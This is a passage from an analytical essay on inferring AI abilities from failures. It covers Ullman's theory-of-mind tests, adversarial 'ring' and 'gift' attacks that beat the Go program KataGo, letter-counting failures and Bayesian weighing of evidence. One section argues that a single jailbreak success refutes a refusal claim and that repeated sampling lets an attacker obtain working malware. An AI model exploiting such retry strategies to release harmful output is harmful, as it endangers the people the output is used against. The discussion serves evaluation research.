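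A pencil gives a person room to compute without changing the question. If she succeeds with it, lack of room probably caused her earlier failures. A machine that has only memorized the times table will do no better with a pencil, because it has no procedure to write down.

Ullman describes the change from small numbers to large ones as a simple alteration. The rule stays the same, but applying it takes more work, because 5 × 5 takes one single-digit multiplication while 213 × 261 takes nine and several additions. Ullman's theory-of-mind stories are better evidence than his analogy in this respect. Making the bag transparent does not lengthen the reasoning and arguably shortens it, because Sam can see the popcorn. A defender of GPT-3.5 therefore cannot easily blame its failure on a lack of room to work through the reasoning.

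Ullman is right that we shouldn't simply average the results. A hundred questions are just enough to cover every pair of numbers from 0 to 9. If the claim is about numbers from 0 to 999, there are a million pairs, so the machine has shown that it can do one ten-thousandth of them. In 81% of the million pairs, both numbers have three digits, and the machine has tried only one of those and failed. We can't estimate its success rate on three-digit pairs from one attempt, but we can't estimate it from the 100 easy successes either.

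### Plus and quus

Even if the machine had got 213 × 261 right, its record would still fit more than one rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where he invented a function called quus. If x and y are both below 57, x quus y is the same as x + y. Otherwise, it is 5.

Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 has only done sums that fit both plus and quus. For 68 + 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke's imaginary sceptic argues that no fact about her past behaviour or her mind settles whether she meant plus all along.

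Testing faces a difficulty even if we don't accept that much. If she answers 125, we can exclude quus, but not a similar function that departs from addition at 1,000 or at a million. No finite number of right answers can exclude every such function. But one wrong answer excludes plus, provided the auxiliary assumptions hold.

Most people would dismiss quus as arbitrary, since nobody teaches it and a learner would have no reason to arrive at it. But a learner can arrive at a rule that is wrong in rare cases if that rule is easier to learn than the correct one. This may have happened to a program that plays the board game Go.

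### A Go program that loses to weak players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Players call these points the group's liberties, and a group with few liberties left is in danger.

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned mostly by playing against itself, and it chooses each move by examining many possible continuations, counted in "visits". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best human players. At that setting, their program won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour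 per move on good home hardware.

The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would normally almost certainly beat anyone.

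An earlier attack by the same team is a weaker counterexample. It beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo used no search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game. The attacker then won on points because it had left stones in areas that KataGo would otherwise have scored. Human players would normally remove these stones before counting. KataGo had trained under the computer rules, so the failure was real, but it had little to do with what most people mean by skill at Go. Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing early, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The team found the attack on rings of stones by repeating the training against the repaired version.

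KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested in a forum discussion that the program counts liberties by the wrong rule. The correct rule counts each empty point next to a group once. Wu thinks KataGo instead keeps running totals, with each point on the board adding any liberties of its own and passing the total to its neighbours. This works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can go round and count the same liberties two or three times, so the group looks much safer than it is. Wu estimates that large rings which would expose the error occur in fewer than one in a thousand games, so KataGo could win nearly all its games with the wrong rule.

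Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this is roughly the right account. If so, KataGo's rule resembles quus, but for an understandable reason. The correct rule needs a record of which points the program has already counted, and keeping that record almost never helps in ordinary games. A long run of victories also did little to expose the problem. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did.

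### Retreating to a narrower claim

Nobody can now claim that KataGo beats every human every time, but its defenders can make a narrower claim. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, who worked on the attack, says his team has started to call such programs "typically superhuman". Wu calls them "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". An explainer of the result on an internet forum goes further in its title, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. They seem to differ over what "superhuman" means, not over how KataGo plays. Gleave and Wu use the word to mean that a program is reliably superhuman against ordinary opponents, while in the forum title's sense a loss to strong human players is enough to refute the claim.

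A retreat like this can be honest, but it can also be a way of never admitting error. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described the options in *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary classroom discussion of the theorem that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a student brings up a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response, which Lakatos calls monster-barring, is to say that the hollow cube was never a proper polyhedron. Another, exception-barring, is to restrict the theorem to a class of solids for which its defenders think it holds.

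In his later work on scientific theories, Lakatos proposed a way to tell good repairs from bad ones. Changing a theory after a failed prediction improves it if the new version also predicts something nobody has checked yet, and that prediction turns out to be right. A change that only accommodates the failure does not improve the theory.

We can apply this to ability claims. In Ullman's story, a friend tells Sam about the popcorn and Sam believes her. Ullman notes that one could explain GPT-3.5's wrong answer by saying that Sam may have stopped trusting her friend or forgotten what the friend said. This is worthless as an excuse for one story, but it also implies that GPT-3.5 will answer correctly if the story adds that Sam remembers her friend's words and still trusts them. If a defender of the ability claim tests that prediction and it holds, they have learned something about what the model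 can do.

The claim that KataGo is superhuman on average can't be used to predict which games it will lose. It is much more useful to know that KataGo misjudges large rings, because that applies to positions nobody has tried. When Wu edited misjudged positions to break the ring, while leaving the enemy stones inside it surrounded, KataGo no longer misjudged them. According to Wang and colleagues, people have also beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai by exploiting the same weakness.

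Wu's explanation of the boundary held up less well. He thought rings were a problem partly because KataGo is a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by building a strong Go program on a vision transformer, which does not have that restriction. An attacker that used rings beat it in 78% of games. The failure is therefore not limited to convolutional networks, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

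Tseng and colleagues also tested two attempts to train the weakness away. In the first, KataGo's developers had begun to start a small share of its practice games from positions with rings, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. In the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo for nine rounds. In each round, an attacker learned to beat KataGo, and then KataGo learned to beat the attacker. The resulting versions of KataGo were good at resisting the attacks they had trained on but still lost to new ones.

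| Defence | New attack | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo of December 2023) | Two "gift" stones, no ring | 512 visits | 91% |
| The same, with more practice (KataGo of May 2024) | A larger, oblong ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring with many stones about to fall | 512 visits | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 visits | 78% |

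The defences helped somewhat. The attack that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program used 4,096 visits. But to a human player the rings differ only slightly, and people find them all about equally easy to handle. The narrower claim that "KataGo can now handle rings" kept failing on the cases it was supposed to cover.

The "gift" attack refutes a different claim, that KataGo fails only on large rings. In this attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, expecting to take one back, and then cannot do so because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. A defender who falls back on "superhuman except for rings" predicts that KataGo will fail on large rings, as Wu said it does, and that it will be superhuman everywhere else. Tseng and colleagues confirmed the first prediction and refuted the second.

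### Inferences from a single patient

Neuropsychologists study people with brain damage to find out how undamaged minds work. In the 1980s they debated how much they could learn from one patient, and Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, argued for studying patients one at a time.

The patient K.F. shows why a single case can refute a theory. Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington reported in 1970 that he could reliably repeat back only one or two spoken digits, whereas most people manage about seven. According to a leading theory of the time, information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, so K.F. should have had great trouble learning anything new. But his long-term learning was normal. If the theory allows no exceptions, one such patient refutes it, no matter how many other patients fit it.

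The theory's defenders could still question the auxiliary assumption that K.F. had lost all of his short-term memory. He remembered digits better when he read them than when he heard them, so perhaps he had lost only one kind of short-term memory and was learning through another. This was a good defense by Lakatos's standard, because it implied that researchers would find patients with the opposite pattern of damage.

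Averages over a group can hide what a single case reveals. Suppose one patient can read familiar words but not invented ones like "blean", and another can read invented words but stumbles over irregular ones like "yacht". Averaging their scores would make them look mediocre at reading both invented and irregular words, though neither patient is. Ullman similarly objects to averaging 100 easy multiplications with one hard one.

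But a single patient's failure is harder to interpret than K.F.'s surprising success. The failed task may be harder than the ones the patient can do, so that any damage would affect it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second patient with the reverse pattern. Generalizing from patients to everyone else also requires assuming that undamaged minds have much the same structure, and that damage removes parts of it without building new ones. Researchers who study a language model do not need the assumption about shared structure if their claim is only about that model, but they need something like it to conclude from GPT-3.5's failure that language models in general lack theory of mind.

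Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, disputed that only single patients allow valid inferences, and thought the choice between groups and individuals was not worth arguing about. Researchers have since increasingly used case series, which combine features of both approaches. Schwartz and Dell, in *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology*, describe these as studies that give the same tests to a sample of related patients and try to explain how and why they differ. Each patient's results are kept separate, so an unusual result is not hidden by an average, and researchers can also see whether the pattern recurs in other patients. The fourteen transparent-container stories of Pi and colleagues serve a similar purpose for language models.

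### When one success is enough

With harmful abilities, the burden of proof is reversed. If a developer claims that a model cannot give instructions for making a weapon, meaning that it will not do so under any conditions, one success refutes the claim. A thousand refusals do not establish it, just as a thousand correct sums do not establish that a model always adds correctly. Somebody may still find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to give out information its developers trained it to withhold.

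One success may also matter much more in practice when the ability is harmful, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only the existence claim to be true. A model that writes working malware 1% of the time is very unreliable. But if an attacker can ask 100 times and recognize a version that works, the chance of getting at least one is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100), assuming the attempts are independent.

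Inferring an ability from a harmful success also requires auxiliary assumptions. The instructions have to work, not just look convincing, and the tester must not have supplied the difficult part in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. A model might be unable to create malware even though inexperienced programmers can create malware by using it. A model that fails every test when working alone could therefore still help people do harm.

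## Which other explanations of a failure must be excluded?

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, start from the premise that a system can perform well without competence and perform badly despite having it. They cite Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) for the usual definition of competence as a system's internal knowledge. Because some people object to saying that a language model knows anything, they instead define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions.

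Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models almost entirely when the models succeed. When a model does well, somebody will ask whether it memorized the answers, but few people ask whether a failure had a cause other than a missing ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake auxiliary oversight, and suspect it comes from a reasonable wish not to treat chatbots as if they were people.

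They don't count how often researchers make the mistake. Guest and Martin complained of the opposite habit in brain research, where people explain away a network's failures and accept its successes at face value. Either habit leads to bad conclusions, because researchers consider rival explanations for only the successes or only the failures.

### Failing a test in spite of having the ability

A test may require something besides the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. They matter a lot with young children, who may misunderstand a question or forget part of it. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) distinguishes task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into stories about shopping adds a task demand, because the child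 must also understand the stories.

In one experiment, Hu and Frank used two methods to test models' knowledge of English grammar with pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the first, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences. In the second, they showed the model both sentences and asked it to reply with 1 or 2 for the more grammatical one, which also requires the model to understand the question and report a judgment. Across their experiments, models scored lower when the task demanded more, and the gap was largest for small models and those with less training. Hu and Levy (2023) had already compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* and concluded that a wrong answer to such a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks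 the grammatical knowledge.

This explanation does little to explain GPT-3.5's answers to Ullman, because he read the probability of the next word directly and did not ask the model to comment on anything.

Task demands can also make a comparison with people unfair. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

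A second cause of misleading failures is too little computation. A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to answer a question immediately if the answer takes many steps. Writing out the steps first, called a chain of thought, gives the model more computation because it does another round for each extra token. But the written steps also put the problem into words, which could help for reasons other than the added computation.

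Millière and Rathkopf find a cleaner example in the work of Geiping and colleagues (2025), whose model Huginn can repeat its internal processing many times before it produces a word. In one test sentence, somebody makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but has to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few rounds of processing, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds. Neither the model nor the question had changed, so the early mistake was due to too little processing.

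Finally, a model may have a correct procedure and another process that interferes with it. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The network memorized the answers to its training problems and also formed a general procedure. It still did badly on new problems until further training removed the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the procedure.

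Anyone who saw only the network's answers during that period would have concluded that it had merely memorized them. Nanda and colleagues could tell otherwise because they examined its internal workings. Interference of this kind can explain why a model fails despite having a general method, but it doesn't support a claim that the model is reliable, since a correct procedure that never determines the answer is useless to a bank, for example.

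### Adding the missing step to Ullman's stories

The story about the transparent container leaves the reader to infer that people can see inside it, that somebody who reads the label is probably looking at the container too, and that somebody who sees ice cream through the side will recognize it. Pi and colleagues designed their method, SCALPEL, to find out which of these inferences a model fails to make. They add one inference at a time to the story and measure how much accuracy rises.

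The tests used the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each percentage below is based on 280 answers, and guessing would have scored 50%.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent (Ullman's variant) | 22% | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
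| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, looks at the container and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads the label, looks at the container and recognizes what it says | not tested | 27% |
| She reads the label, looks at the container and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so misunderstanding that word probably didn't cause the failure. Saying that the character looks at the container helped, but both models still did worse than guessing. GPT-4 reached 90% only when the story said that she recognizes what is inside.

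Pi and colleagues added the last two versions to test other explanations of that jump. The extra sentence puts more words between the label and the question, which might weaken the label's influence. It also mentions the character's mind, which might remind the model to think about what she knows. The sentence about recognizing what the label says is just as long but raised GPT-4's score to only 27%. The version with "visualizes" refers to her mind without saying that she knows the contents, and it raised the score to 56%. Both effects seem to be real, but they don't account for the whole gain. Pi and colleagues could not repeat the check on GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn that release by then.

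Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns but have a less robust theory of mind than people. Adding the sentence about recognizing the contents doesn't make a story more like Kosinski's originals, so resemblance to training text is unlikely to explain the improvement. People fail some variants too. Pi and colleagues note that participants in a study by Strachan and colleagues (2024) were relatively unsuccessful with transparent containers.

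How much this failure counts against GPT-4's theory of mind depends on whether the missing step is part of theory of mind. Pi and colleagues think it arguably is, since working out what people know from what they see is a large part of understanding them. If so, GPT-4 lacked that part of the ability. It could usually infer what the character loves eating from what she recognizes, which supports the claim that it had part of the ability. GPT-3.5's failure remains largely unexplained. Its score of 54% is only slightly better than guessing, so it may also have been missing other steps that nobody supplied.

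### Can a model see the letters in "strawberry"?

Sometimes the input doesn't seem to show the model the thing it is asked about. A well-known question that chatbots got wrong in 2024 was how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), most models answered two instead of three. The primer attributes the error to tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens, because the model receives only a number for each token. If "berry" is one token, its number doesn't show that the word has two r's.

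Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, accept this explanation. They compare the failure to a limit of perception and say it supports no strong conclusion about the model's cognitive abilities. Similarly, miscounting coins in a dark room doesn't show that a person can't count.

If models miscount letters because of tokenization, they should count better when they receive the letters one at a time. Xu and Ma (2024) tested this with 500 words in *LLM The Genius Paradox*. They put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and also changed the tokenization so that every letter became a separate token. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

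Xu and Ma also gave models film reviews spelled out in single characters and asked whether each review was positive or negative. The models did only slightly worse than on the normal text, where they had been right more than 90% of the time. This is evidence against the explanation that models read words spelled out like this badly because they rarely encounter them.

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, came to a similar conclusion from the mistakes that eight models made on 10,000 words. Most of the models seldom reported a letter that wasn't in the word. Their errors rose sharply when a letter occurred more than once, and whether two occurrences fell in the same token made little difference. The models could apparently tell which letters a word had, but not how many of each. GPT-4o, the best of the eight, made a mistake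 on 17% of the words.

More failures at counting letters do not in themselves support the tokenization account. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains why tokens should make counting hard and reports that GPT-4o often miscounted the r's in a set of 7,790 words, but a model that saw every letter and could not count would also fail. Tokens do seem to matter for some other questions about letters. In *CharBench* (2025), a large benchmark, tokenization was only weakly connected with counting errors, but models were worse at finding a letter's position if it lay inside a long token.

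Letting the model work in steps did help. The primer notes that GPT-4 gets "strawberry" right if the user first asks it to list the letters and then asks how many are r's. The list gives the model separate letters as well as more room to compute, but separate letters alone had not helped in Xu and Ma's tests. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it made no mistakes on Xu and Ma's four tasks, which also included counting all the letters in a word. Models trained for programming could write code that counted perfectly, even though they were bad at giving the number directly.

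GPT-4o could therefore count letters, and its wrong answers came largely from having to answer immediately. It would still have been false to claim that its direct answers were reliable. Xu and Ma also reworded their questions, but this did not eliminate the failures.

### Hints that help even when they are wrong

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general way to locate the source of a failure. It studies multimodal models, which take in images and video as well as text, on tasks that depend on several smaller tasks, called prerequisites. For example, a model may put pictures of a scene in the wrong order because it reasons badly about time or because it misjudges where the camera was. For each prerequisite, Hu and colleagues add the right answer to the prompt, add a wrong answer, or add nothing.

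The CADET benchmark breaks 10 tasks down into 46 smaller ones. The 12 models tested on it include GPT-5.4 and several of Google's Gemini models. The table gives average accuracy for questions that have prerequisites.

| Type of question | No help | Right prerequisites supplied | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | about half |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
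| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

Without help, the models did worst on cognitive questions, but more than half of those errors disappeared when the models had the right information to reason from. This suggests that many of those errors came from missing information rather than poor reasoning. Most of the spatial and temporal errors remained, so a missing ability is a better explanation for them.

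The share of errors removed is

(accuracy with help − accuracy without help) / (1 − accuracy without help).

By the same formula, we calculate from Pi and colleagues' results that telling the model the character recognizes the contents removed 87% of GPT-4's errors and 41% of GPT-3.5's.

The prerequisite a model scores lowest on when tested separately may not be the one that causes the final failure. In one six-part CADET task, supplying the answer to a single part raised accuracy on the last question from 27% to 65%, but that part did not have the lowest score.

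The wrong prerequisite answers lowered accuracy on perception and spatial questions for all 12 models, but on cognitive questions 10 of the 12 did better with wrong answers than with none. A false statement about where a car is may still lead a model to check where the cars are. So a gain after a hint doesn't prove that the model lacked the information in the hint.

A tester therefore needs to compare a helpful hint with a wrong or irrelevant one. Pi and colleagues compared a sentence about recognizing the contents, which raised GPT-4's accuracy by 69 percentage points, with one about recognizing the label, which raised it by 7. The comparison in CADET is less even because Hu and colleagues gave the wrong answers only in text but often marked the right ones on the image as well.

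### Can every failure be excused?

A failure can have so many possible causes that someone determined to defend a model may always find another excuse. This is the practical danger in Duhem's problem, because a claim about ability that is defended against every failure no longer predicts anything.

Millière and Rathkopf's account of task demands suggests that we must exclude auxiliary demands. To count as auxiliary, a demand must make performance worse and be conceptually independent of the ability in question. We can test the first condition by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the model succeeds. Until somebody does this, the explanation is only a guess. For counting errors, removing the tokenization obstacle did little to improve performance, but letting models work through the problem before answering helped.

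It can be harder to judge whether the cause of a failure is independent of the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched or beat average human performance on analogies between strings of letters. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) put the alphabet in a different order, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new order forces a model to count positions, which it does badly without a tool such as one that runs Python code. This explanation can be tested, because it implies that a model with the tool will do much better. Even if it does, a critic could say that finding one's way around an unfamiliar alphabet is part of reasoning by analogy.

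Before we can say that a failure shows the absence of an ability, we have to decide which features are essential to the ability and which merely accompany it in people. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. The more features we include in "theory of mind", for example, the fewer failures we can attribute to something other than a lack of it.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue mainly against dismissing models too quickly, but they also think some failures should count. In their view, we can infer from a failure that an ability is absent only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the ability. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on other teachers' tests. Her tutor would have good reason to wonder whether she had cheated or memorized questions that he reused.

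The "strawberry" example shows that an alternative explanation can sound equally good before anyone has checked it. A missing ability is the best explanation when the failure occurs across many forms of the task and continues after the likely obstacles are removed. The case is stronger if the missing ability also explains which wrong answers the model gives. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes letter-counting tests on which some open models did about as well as random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Versions of Gemma and Qwen nearly always answered with the same number, usually 1, and LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts, so the models do not seem to have been counting in these tests.

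A model that always answers 1 when asked how many times a letter occurs in a word will be right whenever the letter occurs once. Those right answers look like counting until we try a word in which the letter occurs twice. We should therefore test other explanations for successes as well as failures. If we suspect that a model relied on a shortcut, we should try items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT. Without such tests, "it probably memorized that" is as much a guess as "it probably couldn't see the letters."

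The test can be hard to apply to successes because companies seldom publish their training data, and newly written items like Kosinski's may still be too close to familiar ones. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how different a new item has to be.

### Four checks on a failure

Before counting a failure against an ability, a tester can take four steps.

1. Resample. Ask exactly the same question about twenty times and record how often the answer is wrong. If it is wrong once or twice, treat it as a slip.
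2. Reword. Change the phrasing and the unimportant details while keeping the right answer the same, and look for ambiguities in the question.
3. Supply the missing step. State an inference that the model may have failed to make, and in a separate run add a wrong or irrelevant statement of the same length. If only the right statement helps, decide whether the step is part of the ability or a separate requirement.
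4. Allow more computation. Let the model reason at length before it answers, without giving it any new information about the problem.

The first two steps establish that a failure is robust, and the other two test whether something besides a missing ability explains it. Pi and colleagues took the first three steps with the transparent containers. But they limited replies to 30 tokens, so their results do not show whether GPT-4 would have made the missing inference by itself if it had been able to reason first.

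## How far does one failure shift the odds between memorization and a general method?

A failure that survives these checks still has to be weighed against the model's successes. We can do this with Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change probabilities. For two rival hypotheses, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

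The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true as it is if the other is true. Suppose we think two hypotheses are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1, and then see a result four times as probable under the first. The odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the first, which is a probability of 80%.

### The multiplication example in numbers

Ullman's imaginary machine got 100 easy products right and then failed on 213 × 261. Let G be the hypothesis that it uses a general method, and M the hypothesis that it has memorized answers. A machine with a general method can slip, and a machine with a memorized table can make a lucky guess, so neither hypothesis makes any result certain. Suppose the success rates are:

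| Hypothesis | Familiar items, such as 5 × 5 | Unfamiliar items, such as 213 × 261 |
|---|---|---|
| G (general method) | 99% | 99% |
| M (memorization) | 99% | 1% |

These figures are invented, but real models can recall familiar facts about this well. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the birthdays of public figures. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so the model could only answer from memory. It gave the correct date for 99% of the people mentioned most often online and 23% of those mentioned least.

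The probability of 100 successes on familiar items is 0.99^100, or about 37%, under both hypotheses, so the successes leave the odds unchanged. The probability of failing on 213 × 261 is 99% under memorization but only 1% under a general method, so the failure favours memorization by 99 to 1. If the odds started even, the probability of memorization is now 99%.

This supports Ullman's refusal to average the 101 results. But it doesn't follow that failures always count for more than successes, as we can see from all four possible results:

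| Result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Right on a familiar item | 1 |
| Wrong on a familiar item | 1 |
| Right on an unfamiliar item | 99 to 1 in favour of G |
| Wrong on an unfamiliar item | 99 to 1 in favour of M |

How strongly a result counts as evidence, whether it is a success or a failure, depends on how much its probability differs between the two hypotheses. If the machine had got 5 × 5 wrong, we would have learned nothing about which hypothesis is true, because that mistake is equally unlikely under both. If it had got 213 × 261 right, that would have favoured G as strongly as the wrong answer favoured M.

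Failures count for more than successes when we can't tell which items are familiar. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain product was in the machine's training data. Under M, its chance of answering correctly is then also 50% (half of 99% plus half of 1%). A right answer favours G by only 0.99/0.5, or about 2 to 1, while a wrong answer still favours M by 0.5/0.01, or 50 to 1. Testers of language models are often in this position, so they have a reason to take failures more seriously even if they have no general distrust of machines.

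A researcher who knows the training data can sometimes learn from familiar items too. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) compares how well models predict sequences they were trained on and sequences held back from training. All the sequences come from a known grammar, so researchers can calculate how well a model that fully knew the grammar would predict them. A model that predicts the familiar sequences better than that must have memorized something about which sequences it saw.

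### How often would a general method fail?

The ratio of 99 to 1 depends heavily on the assumption that a general method would fail on 213 × 261 only 1% of the time.

| How often G fails on items like 213 × 261 | How strongly one failure favours M |
|---|---|
| Never | Without limit |
| 0.1% | 990 to 1 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 |
| 10% | 9.9 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.65 to 1 |

In the top row, one failure reduces the probability of G to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it again. This is how a single counterexample refutes a claim that allows no exceptions. In the bottom row, one failure raises the probability of M only from 50% to 62% if the odds started even.

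A failure rate near 60% was realistic for language models in 2023, at least when they had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 46% of three-digit products right when McCoy and colleagues tested it, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) quotes 59% from earlier work by Dziri and colleagues. Most models now get more than 90% right without writing out any reasoning, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). These are success rates for whole models, so they are only a rough guide to how often a general method would fail. Still, the difficulty of multiplying without written working is a weaker excuse for a failure on 213 × 261 now than it was in 2023.

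The excuse also has consequences for the easy items. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, give a formula for a method whose steps go wrong independently. If each step fails with probability p, the chance of getting all N steps right is

(1 − p)^N.

If we ignore the additions, 213 × 261 takes nine steps and 5 × 5 takes one. A method that fails on 60% of three-digit products must get each step wrong about 10% of the time, since 0.9^9 is about 0.4. It should then fail on about ten of the 100 easy questions. Its chance of getting all 100 right is about 1 in 26,000, compared with 37% for M. The easy successes, which made no difference before, would now favour M by nearly 10,000 to 1.

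A defender of G can avoid this by saying that the errors occur in carrying and adding, which 5 × 5 doesn't require, or that only long products need more computation than the machine has available. Researchers can test the first reply with long products that need no carrying, and the second by letting the machine write out its work.

Real models don't fit the formula very well. Balter and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply as products required more work, often to nearly zero for the hardest. The models still read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so misreading was not the main cause. We would expect this decline from a general method that slips, but longer products are also rarer in training text, so M predicts a decline too.

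The size of the decline is more informative. Patil and colleagues quote Dziri and colleagues' figures for GPT-4, which show 59% accuracy when multiplying two three-digit numbers and 4% with two four-digit numbers. The four-digit problem takes 16 single-digit multiplications instead of nine, so independent slips would lower accuracy only to about 39% (0.59^(16/9)).

Patil and colleagues found an even sharper drop when they gave models chains of simple sums in which each step uses the result of the one before. GPT-4o Mini solved every chain of up to four steps and none of five or more. The researchers attribute failures on long chains to compounding errors, but those would cause a gradual decline. The sudden drop suggests a fixed limit, or perhaps a problem with how the test presented or scored the longer chains.

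### A method that is usually right

Suppose the machine got ten unfamiliar products right and failed on one. Of the two hypotheses compared so far, G (a general method) gives this record a probability of 0.99^10 × 0.01, or about 0.9%, and M (memorization) gives it 0.01^10 × 0.99, or about 1 in 10^20. (Allowing for the failure to come at any point would multiply both probabilities by 11 and leave their ratio unchanged.) The record favors G over M by roughly 10^18 to 1, so memorization is no longer a serious possibility.

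But the machine might have a partial method, P, that gets 90% of unfamiliar products right. Under P, the probability of the record is 0.9^10 × 0.1, or about 3.5%, which is about 3.9 times its probability under G. The failure is then evidence against a general method, but no longer evidence for memorization.

A ratio of 3.9 is not very strong evidence, and it overstates the case for P because we chose the 90% success rate after seeing the record. No other fixed rate would fit noticeably better. If we had instead assumed under P that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, P's probability would be spread across many possible records, and this one would have a probability of only 1/132, or about 0.8%. G would then be slightly ahead.

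Testing the machine on more unfamiliar products would help to separate G from P. Twenty more correct answers would favour G by 6.7 to 1 (0.99^20/0.9^20), enough to put G ahead overall. A faster way is to make P more specific. Suppose the machine multiplies correctly but always forgets to carry when it adds up the partial products. It would get 112 × 321 right, because the partial products 112, 2,240 and 33,600 add up without any carrying. For 213 × 261, it would answer 54,593 instead of 55,593. We can then test it on another product that needs a carry at that stage. P predicts a failure, while G gives failure a probability of only 1%, so a single failure would favour P by about 100 to 1.

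This version of P also predicts which wrong answer the machine will give. So far we have treated all wrong answers alike, but some are much more probable on one hypothesis than on another. Suppose the machine answers 55,583, which has one wrong digit. If half of all slips in a general method change a single digit, the probability of such an error on G is half of 1%, or 0.5%. For a memorizer that guesses a five-digit number at random, the probability is only about 0.05%, because 44 of the 90,000 five-digit numbers differ from 55,593 in exactly one digit. This wrong answer would therefore favour G over M by about 10 to 1.

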